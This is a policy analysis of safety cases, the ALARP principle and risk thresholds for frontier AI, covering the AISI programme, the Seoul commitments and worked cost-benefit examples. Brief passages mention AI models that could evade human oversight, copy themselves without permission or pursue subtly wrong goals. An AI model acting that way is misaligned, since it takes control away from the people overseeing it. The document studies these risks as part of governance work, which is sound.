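The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. AISI explained in *Safety cases at AISI* that capability tests were enough for existing models, which could not cause an irreversible loss of human control. Nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, so the institute planned "sketches". Each would work out in detail how one safety method might support an argument and what evidence it would need, with guesses where the research did not exist. AISI's partners included two frontier AI companies and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

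AISI adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires an argument that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". The programme statement sets no level of acceptable risk and does not mention ALARP, although AISI is part of the UK government and UK safety law is based on that principle. The statement is a research plan and imposes no duties on anyone.

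### The reply from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these proposals use the term "safety case" but omit most of the method. All three work at the University of York, a long-standing centre for research on safety cases. The proposals justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but the record of those industries is no reason to adopt safety cases for AI if the AI version uses none of their techniques.

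Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of the AI proposals. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step in the argument. The AI proposals, as they read them, call a model safe because nobody could make it do anything terrible just before release. A safety case in the York sense would start before training and continue until the developer retired the model. The developer would have to consider whether to remove material on biological weapons from the training data, and whether to build a model at all if its design would make its reasoning harder for people to read.

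The other missing element is hazard analysis. Engineers list the sources of harm and the events that could lead to it. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and record what they did. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to the danger that a model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The training data are too vast to remove every relevant fact, so the developer trains the model to refuse such requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard to catch what gets through. Refusal training can also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer has to decide whether to accept that.

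Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI proposals skip the first step by starting from catastrophe. A model that pursues a slightly wrong goal might do minor damage in one setting and enormous damage in another. They ask whether the fault becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who would decide.

The complaint about timing applies well to Clymer and colleagues, who focus on the decision to deploy and say only that their framework "could also be adapted" to decisions about training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to sketch the safety case when planning a training run, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this guidance but call it brief.

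They also reject hard standards, arguing that safety cases belong to a flexible system in which the regulator sets goals. But in Britain, HSE sets goals and also holds firms to fixed requirements where good practice is settled. Hard standards for the better-understood dangers of AI could work in much the same way.

Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But the proposal for AI would keep the safety case and have somebody else write a risk case in reply, so the earlier rejection is weak evidence against it.

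### The BIG argument

A year earlier, Habli and colleagues had shown what a fuller safety case might look like. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument has four connected parts, which cover the ethics of using the system, the wider system around the model, models built for a single purpose, and general-purpose models. They say most work on frontier AI considers only the general-purpose model, in isolation from any particular use. In their view, such a model cannot cause harm on its own. For example, a model that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous only if someone with hostile intentions and the necessary resources can use it, so the safety case has to address those circumstances too.

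Habli and colleagues' outline of the BIG argument calls for a "proportionate approach to risk reduction", but it does not name ALARP or say how disproportionate a cost must be before a developer may stop. They also do not want developers to achieve safety by unjustifiably sacrificing values such as fairness and human autonomy. Such losses fall mostly on users and the public, so HSE would not let a firm count them as costs. A developer could therefore find more reasons to reject a safeguard under the BIG argument than under the British duty, though some of those reasons might be good.

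### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite his essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) for the claim that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Staff who are asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and the release date gives them another motive. A risk report can conclude that the risks are high and still serve its purpose.

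Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a safety case done badly. Engineers call this "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. A proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

This is only a partial answer, because a team can collect evidence for years and still favour the evidence that suits it. Paper safety is also a problem in the industries that the York authors hold up as models, and the Nimrod review found it in the armed forces, which had long experience of safety cases. Habli and colleagues say that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, and report critics' complaint that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work in regulation. The obvious remedy for one-sided reasoning is to pay someone to argue the other side. Buhl and colleagues mention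 risk cases for this purpose, which makes the York authors' dismissal of risk cases harder to defend.

### Can ALARP cope with an infinite harm?

Feakins and colleagues propose ALARP as a way to handle AI risks that seem infinite. Engineers usually measure a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction or the total disempowerment of humanity, the severity "would appear to be infinite", and so would the risk. Feakins and colleagues say ALARP eases this difficulty because the "risk owner" may deploy the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They endorse the principle for frontier AI but do not draft a legal duty or say how a regulator would enforce it.

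The arithmetic goes the other way. Write *C* for the cost of a safeguard, *p* for the amount by which it lowers the probability of the harm, *H* for the value of avoiding the harm, and *k* for the disproportion factor. The developer must adopt the safeguard unless

C > k × p × H.

If *H* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any safeguard that reduces the risk at all. No finite cost can exceed it, so every such safeguard becomes compulsory. Cancelling the model is the most effective safeguard, so ALARP taken literally would require the developer to cancel it. The disproportion factor makes no difference, since ten times infinity is still infinity. The test also cannot rank safeguards, because halving the risk and lowering it by a billionth have the same infinite benefit.

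If the harm is finite, ALARP eventually lets the developer stop adding safeguards. Suppose the harm is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, with the £2 million per life and the factor of 10 from the earlier plant example. A safeguard that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, so the ceiling on required spending is £160 million, and the developer may reject a version that costs £1 billion. If the same safeguard lowers the probability by one in a million, the ceiling is £160 billion, and hardly any company could justify refusing it on cost. Nobody can currently tell which of these two reductions is right for a given safeguard. HSE's values also come from small changes in individual risk, and multiplying them by the world's population applies them far beyond that use. The values leave out future generations, and counting those soon makes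 the harm effectively infinite again.

Courts and inspectors rarely do this calculation. An inspector could reasonably say that a ruinously expensive precaution with no noticeable effect was not worth taking, even against extinction. But the inspector would have to treat the harm as finite or the effect as zero. HSE assumes the worst when a probability is highly uncertain, which would favour requiring the precaution.

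A limit of tolerability helps with part of this, because it caps the probability of the catastrophe without valuing the harm, and so works even when the harm has no finite value. Below the cap, however, the duty to keep reducing risk still applies, and deciding how far to reduce it means weighing the infinite harm again. A developer can stop only if there is also a lower boundary, below which the chance of extinction is broadly acceptable. Someone would have to choose that boundary, and expected harm could not guide the choice, because any chance of an infinite harm is infinitely bad.

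The developer would also have to show that the risk was below the threshold. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly probability of an accident is below about 3/*n*. To support the figure of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Any real safety case would therefore have to rest on the argument that the model cannot or will not cause one, and on how much the reviewer trusts that argument.

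Good practice is the more promising solution because it avoids the multiplication. An inspector can check whether a machine has the standard guard without knowing the value of a life. Frontier AI has few such standards, which Feakins and colleagues count among the greatest obstacles to safety cases for it. Where there is no established good practice, the firm has to weigh risk against sacrifice again, which brings back the problem of infinite harm.

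Until there are standards, whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether it is low enough. Feakins and colleagues give that authority to the risk owner or duty-holder, which for a frontier model would normally be the developer. In Britain, inspectors and courts can overrule the firm's judgement. A developer that judged its own case could call its risk ALARP without that check.

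Buhl and colleagues suggest that standards could develop from safety cases. Regulators would use safety cases for the most advanced models, see which safeguards worked, and turn those into precise rules for later models of similar capability. This would gradually establish good practice for levels of capability that models had already reached, but the first model to reach each new level would still have none to follow.

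## May 2024: the Seoul commitments and the idea of intolerable risk

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI companies each promised to announce the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A company can set such a limit without waiting for good practice, which takes years to accumulate. The promise resembles the top band of HSE's triangle.

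### The British menu of October 2023

The UK government had published a similar idea seven months earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), released on 27 October, a few days before the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The document describes nine groups of practices that frontier developers were already following or that researchers had suggested. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

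The thresholds should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. The document also suggests lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a developer starts acting before a model reaches the main one. Because the public bears much of the risk, developers might publish their thresholds and consult outsiders, including governments, when setting them.

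After adding safeguards, the developer would reassess the residual risk and decide whether more safeguards were needed. At this step, *Emerging processes* says that developers may use risk acceptance criteria, such as accepting a risk only once it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The passage does not explain the phrase or mention gross disproportion. ALARP is therefore an option in the document, and a weak one, since the government stressed that nothing in the document was policy and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

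Companies and researchers had also helped shape the idea. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023 and that the first pilot began that September. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

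### What ministers and companies signed

Governments and companies signed separate texts at the AI Seoul Summit. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement refers to "severe" risks and does not use the word "intolerable". Its examples are models that could meaningfully help non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission.

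The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such a threshold shows where a model needs safeguards, but does not specify how much risk may remain once they are in place.

The companies had made their promises the day before, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

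The commitments are voluntary. Their text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, has eight numbered paragraphs. These are the parts that bear on how much risk a company may accept:

| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it chose them | Where the thresholds lie, and what counts as adequate |
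| II | To define them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" | Whom to ask, and whether to take the advice |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To continue only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all | The assessment |
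| VII | To be open with the public about how it is carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The preamble lets them change their approach later, as long as they publish their reasons. The text does not prevent a company from raising its thresholds this way.

Paragraph II uses "threshold" to mean the point at which a risk would be intolerable if the company did nothing about it, while paragraph IV uses it to mean a limit on the risk that remains after the company has acted. The difference matters when a company defines its thresholds by what a model can do, as the text allows. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not remove the model's knowledge of them, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it however good the filter is. In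 that case, paragraph IV makes sense only if adequate safeguards count as bringing the risk back below the threshold, and the text does not define "adequate".

### What happens below the limit

None of the eight paragraphs requires a company to reduce a risk that is already below its threshold. Paragraph V comes closest by committing companies to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, but it requires them to find additional safeguards only "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds".

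The preamble adds a promise to implement "current best practices" at every level of risk. This resembles HSE's rule that firms must follow relevant good practice, though the practices listed in the preamble are mostly about testing, disclosure and research. The few direct safeguards include protecting unreleased model weights from theft and helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. The list is not exhaustive, so one could argue that a company breaks its promise if it omits a safeguard that the rest of the industry uses. But no inspector has the authority to decide what counts as best practice.

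The text does not mention the cost of safeguards, so a company cannot justify going ahead on the grounds that it cannot afford to bring a risk below its threshold. On paper, this limit is firmer than HSE's, which allows an activity to continue for exceptional reasons. But once a risk is below the threshold, the company does not have to justify leaving out a safeguard.

The only test of proportion, in paragraph VII, concerns publication. A company may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm of disclosing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". This differs from ALARP, under which a firm uses disproportion to justify leaving out a precaution.

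The text does not describe any level of risk as broadly acceptable either. It has one boundary and two bands of risk, compared with two boundaries and three bands in HSE's framework. Risks below the threshold are treated roughly as HSE treats those in its lowest band, though British employers keep their legal duty even there. The commitments therefore use a different standard from ALARP. The companies kept the thresholds and the pause from *Emerging processes*, but dropped the suggestion that they might have to make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

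### Two developers below the same limit

Imagine two developers, North and South, with equally capable models. Each has set its threshold at a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. (HSE's limit for industrial disasters gives the same figure if one scales it in proportion to the number of deaths.)

Without a certain filter, either model would have an 8 in 1,000,000 chance per year of contributing to such an attack. The filter costs £12,000 a year and halves that chance. North installs it and South does not, so North's risk is 4 in 1,000,000 and South's is 8 in 1,000,000. Both are below the threshold of 10 in 1,000,000.

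Under the Seoul commitments, both developers may release their models. South must publish a framework explaining how it keeps risk within its threshold, but the framework need not mention the filter if South can stay within the threshold without it. The only possible objection is that using the filter has become best practice.

To apply ALARP, one values the reduction in risk, using the £2 million per life from the plant example:

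4/1,000,000 × 1,000 people × £2 million = £8,000 a year.

The filter costs one and a half times its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would let South leave it out, but ALARP would require it. Even with a disproportion factor of 2, the lowest that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry, South would have to spend up to £16,000 a year. North would also have to consider the next safeguard in the same way.

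In practice, a British inspector might not press South very hard. South's risk, spread over a country of 70 million people, gives each person about a 1 in 9 billion chance of dying each year, far below HSE's lower boundary.

The Seoul limit matters more when the risk is higher. Suppose a third developer has the same threshold but estimates its model's risk at 1 in 50,000, and the cost of every remaining safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ALARP's weighing test alone would let the developer release the model, but the Seoul commitments would not. But the developer also chose the threshold. If it had chosen 1 in 10,000 and explained why, it could have released the model and kept its commitments.

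### The case for a structure that governments can complete

*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul frameworks as a way to keep risks to "tolerable levels". On this reading, the companies agreed to the upper limit of a tolerability framework, and governments can supply the rest. HSE's own limit for disasters began as ministers' judgement about the installations at Canvey Island. A government could likewise examine the thresholds companies propose, decide which are tolerable and apply those to everyone.

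Parts of both texts support this. The companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments and to align them with relevant international agreements. The ministers recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI. Several supporters also expected law to follow. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Later proposals would have given the commitments legal force in Britain.

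*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the ministers' plan as a sign that governments wanted to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. That goes somewhat beyond what the ministers wrote. They planned to identify thresholds with the companies, and they called having proposals ready for Paris an "ambition".

Governments have found shared thresholds hard to set. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the Paris summit on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that participants saw two obstacles. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past accidents, and they are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. In August 2025, more than a year after Seoul, *Survey on thresholds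 for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may build a model with dangerous capabilities if it mitigates the risk adequately, and has to stop only if it cannot. HSE's top band works in much the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) instead places the commitments in the tradition of the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable, but the allowance for adequate mitigation makes them a poor fit.

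Even if a government set the limit itself and enforced it strictly, South could still leave out its filter. To create the British duty, the government would also have to require companies to keep reducing risk even after it fell below the limit.

### The case that the likeness is only verbal

On the other reading, the commitments have little in common with British safety law beyond the vocabulary. HSE publishes its limits, its inspectors check the firm's work, and the courts can overrule both. Under the commitments, the company chooses the limit, measures the risk and decides whether it has kept its promise. In paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk and compliance, so a company could answer that none do.

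The burden of proof is just as incomplete. Under Paragraph IV, a company should proceed only if it concludes that the residual risk is below the threshold. In principle, missing evidence therefore counts against release, but the company does not have to convince anyone else that the risk is low enough.

A company's thresholds may also be impossible to compare with its rivals'. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who welcomed the commitments in the British press release, warned that thresholds need to be "interoperable". North and South happened to choose the same threshold, but the Seoul commitments did not require them to.

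There was already reason to doubt voluntary commitments. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, one of the best practices that the Seoul signatories promised to follow.

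Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, including ten of the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment, and notes that they include every Chinese signatory.

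A company can publish a framework without adopting everything it promised at Seoul. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six contained both.

Whether companies keep to their frameworks is much harder to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers and found many commitments too vague to check. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Several leading companies have since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

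On 29 September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord under which an independent auditor or evaluator would assess whether a company's controls on its frontier models work. The auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, this accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

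## 2024: risk thresholds, and ALARP as the rule between two limits

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 let a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk or by other factors. In June, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI compared these approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (the later account of the Paris discussions has the same title). They drew on other dangerous industries to work out how limits on risk should affect decisions to train or release a model. They described ALARP as a rule that could apply between two such limits, but did not recommend it over the alternatives.

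### Compute, capability and risk

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Training compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training begins, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that need a closer look.

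A *capability threshold* is an ability that calls for extra safeguards once a model has it, such as giving workable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. Companies can test for capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared.

A *risk threshold* limits the risk directly. For example, the threshold might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. In theory this is the best of the three measures because it concerns the harm itself, but the estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

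When the paper appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on risk. They thought companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was, which can make a capability threshold too strict. The closest thing to a risk threshold was Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they call very vague. The promise also covers the application as a whole, whereas ALARP applies to each further safeguard.

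### Direct and indirect use

Most industries use risk thresholds directly. A company estimates the risk of a planned activity and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

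The indirect method uses the risk threshold to write a simpler rule. The first step is to choose the risk threshold, and the second is to build a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm. The risk model helps to identify the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and any AI model that reaches it must have those safeguards. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way when they consider new requirements for power stations. Simplicity is also part of the appeal of HSE's reliance on good practice.

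Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect method, with direct use as a check in case a capability threshold is in the wrong place. Either way, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the risk estimates improve. Crossing one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to commission more tests from outsiders, but it would not automatically stop a release.

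They also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that seems to permit too much risk, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This exception is generous because nearly every estimate of AI risk is open to doubt, so a company could usually find a reason to set aside an unwelcome one.

Koessler and colleagues recognize that companies have an interest in low estimates. Setting a limit in advance at least stops a company from seeing the result first and then deciding it is acceptable. But it also gives the company a stronger motive to produce an estimate below the limit. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, if necessary by making their own, or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also divide the work so that no assessor produces the final figure. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate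 how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it.

Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have many consequences that their makers cannot foresee or be expected to prevent. The paper replies that regulators would have to specify which effects count. The case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest where a single event could do enormous harm and no company that built on the model could be held responsible for it.

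### Two limits with ALARP between them

The simplest scheme has one risk threshold and requires nothing more of the company when risk is below it, much as the Seoul commitments do. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators can also set several thresholds. Two thresholds produce three bands, like HSE's. A risk in the middle band is acceptable once the company has taken certain steps.

Many industries apply ALARP in this middle tier. The paper describes ALARP in full, including the gross disproportion test, but presents it as one of several options. A regulator could instead require the best available technology, the consent of the people at risk, or only that the company notify someone.

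Under the two-limit scheme, the cost of safeguards also has no effect on what level of risk is unacceptable. It matters only between the limits, where it determines how much more a company must do. A regulator with a single limit can allow for expensive safeguards by setting the limit higher, but the public then bears more risk even from companies that could have reduced it cheaply. With two limits, if a safeguard becomes cheaper, a company that could once refuse it may have to install it, without any change to the limits.

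Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP may keep companies working to reduce risk. They also report criticisms that it is vague, leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation, but they do not say how much weight these deserve. One of the two works they cite for the criticisms is about radiation doses in medicine, where the principle is "as low as reasonably achievable". A patient who refuses a scan for fear of radiation loses its benefit, so excessive caution can harm the person it is meant to protect. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, because the people at risk from a model may never have used it. The criticism that ALARP is vague is harder to dismiss, because British nuclear companies, with decades of experience, make the same complaint.

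The advice that risk estimates should only inform decisions is also hard to reconcile with ALARP as a legal duty. Such a duty determines what a company must do, and in the middle tier that can depend on risk estimates, both to show that a model's risk falls between the two limits and to judge how much a safeguard is worth.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators have set their limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may explain why many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death.

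Regulators agree much less about disasters. Across industries and countries, the annual probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues take their figures for such accidents from a survey that Ehrhart and colleagues wrote for Sandia National Laboratories in 2020. The table adds the result of a formula from the Dutch nuclear regulator.

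| Activity | Unacceptable for 1,000 deaths (yearly probability) | Acceptable for 1,000 deaths (yearly probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Nuclear power, Netherlands | Above 1 in 1 billion | No separate figure |

The British and Swiss bands do not overlap. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year is acceptable under the British figures but too high to be allowed under the Swiss ones. The two sets of figures cover different activities, which may account for part of the gap. The Dutch limit is strict because it falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

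These differences would affect North and South, the two imaginary developers in the discussion of the Seoul commitments, whose yearly risks of an attack that kills 1,000 people were 4 and 8 in 1,000,000. On the British transport figures, both risks fall in the middle tier, so under ALARP South would have to install the filter it left out. On the Swiss figures, neither developer could release its model. Even the target that Buhl and colleagues sketched for a safety case, 1 in 10 million a year, is 100 times the maximum under the Swiss figures.

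The level of a limit also means little until one knows which risks it covers. Until 2016, American regulators set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They then replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the sum of the three old ones. An AI developer with a separate limit for every kind of attack could meet each one and still impose a large overall risk.

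Koessler and colleagues list other choices about scope, including time and place. An annual limit suits the business cycle, but a terrorist may need several years to develop a biological weapon. The harm could happen anywhere in the world. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, the limit should usually apply to marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to a baseline. It is unclear whether that baseline should include existing AI models, or whether a company may also count the models it expects from competitors. If it may, every company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

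They think that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. Shipping was the only industry they found that had clearly done such an analysis systematically. Its regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit should accompany each expected death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. A scientific discovery made with AI might be worth a great deal without adding much to the developer's revenue, so the same method could set the risk limit for AI too low.

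### Pricing a safeguard

The paper does not give a value for a life or specify when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. An example with assumed figures shows what the middle tier would involve.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. It saves two lives a year on average. At £2 million a life the benefit is £4 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer must spend up to

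0.0002 × 10,000 people × £2 million × 10 = £40 million a year.

Now suppose the estimate of the reduction could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| Reduction in yearly probability | Lives saved per year | Benefit per year | Most the developer must spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.02 | £40,000 | £0.4 million |
| 0.0002 | 2 | £4 million | £40 million |
| 0.02 | 200 | £400 million | £4 billion |

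The highest ceiling is 10,000 times the lowest, but the disproportion factor changes the result only tenfold. Choosing a factor of 3 rather than 10 would affect the outcome far less than a new guess about the probability could.

An error of 100 times is easy to make. If assessors estimate the probability of each of the five stages of a biological attack separately, and each estimate is two and a half times too high, the product is about 98 times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but assessors who rely on the same mistaken assumption will tend to err in the same direction.

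Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which builds on the approach of Koessler and colleagues. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the baseline alone is uncertain by a factor of ten. The losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They describe their remaining inputs as illustrative. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor" and gave no figure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise list estimating likelihood and severity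 among the field's unsolved problems.

The upper limit rules out the most extreme estimates. A safeguard cannot remove more risk than the model poses, so if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by 2 percentage points, the chance without it is at least 2 per cent, which any plausible limit would forbid. Suppose the regulator adopts a limit of 0.1 per cent a year, the example figure Clymer and colleagues gave for a period of deployment. Then a safeguard in the middle tier can lower the chance of this attack by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would save ten lives a year on average, and the developer never has to spend more than £200 million a year to prevent it. The £4 billion ceiling no longer applies, because a developer with that much risk may not release the model until it has brought the risk down, whatever the cost.

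But 0.1 per cent is very lenient. The central estimate in the example implies a risk of at least 1 in 5,000 a year, which exceeds the British transport limit for an accident with a tenth as many deaths. Under limits like those in other industries, the dispute would be about whether the developer could release such a model at all, and the cost of the safeguard would be irrelevant.

For risks in the middle tier, how much a developer must spend on a safeguard depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove that the safeguard was worth its cost, it could rely only on the lowest estimate of the risk and demand £0.4 million. If the developer had to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate, it would have to use the highest estimate that still allowed the model to be released, and might have to spend up to £200 million. HSE's treatment of uncertain inputs is closer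 to the second approach.

The weighing test is still useful. A safeguard that costs £300,000 a year is compulsory under every estimate in the table. The developer can also compare two safeguards against the same attack without knowing how likely the attack is: one that halves the risk for £1 million is better than one that removes a tenth of it for £5 million. But once the developer has taken the cheap and obviously effective measures, it can no longer tell from the calculation whether it has done enough.

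### A calculation with data behind it

The same arithmetic works much better for a narrow, testable task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) studies a model used to detect flaws in X-ray images of welds. The model is not frontier AI. Three of the paper's five authors list HSE among their affiliations.

They gave the model 246 test images of known condition and counted each kind of mistake. They then put a cost on every outcome: £350 for an inspector to examine an image, between £500 and £3,000 for a repair, and much more if a weld with an unrepaired flaw fails. Because nobody knows the cost of a failure in advance, they used a range. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average.

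The analysis compares three ways of inspecting welds: the inspector examines every image, the model does so alone, or the model refers an image to the inspector when it reports one of the two most serious flaws. For a sound weld, the combined method costs about £44, against £93 for the model alone and £350 for the inspector. For a flawed weld, the inspector is cheapest, because the model sometimes passes a flaw that later causes a failure. If the three kinds of flaw are equally common, the combined method is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound.

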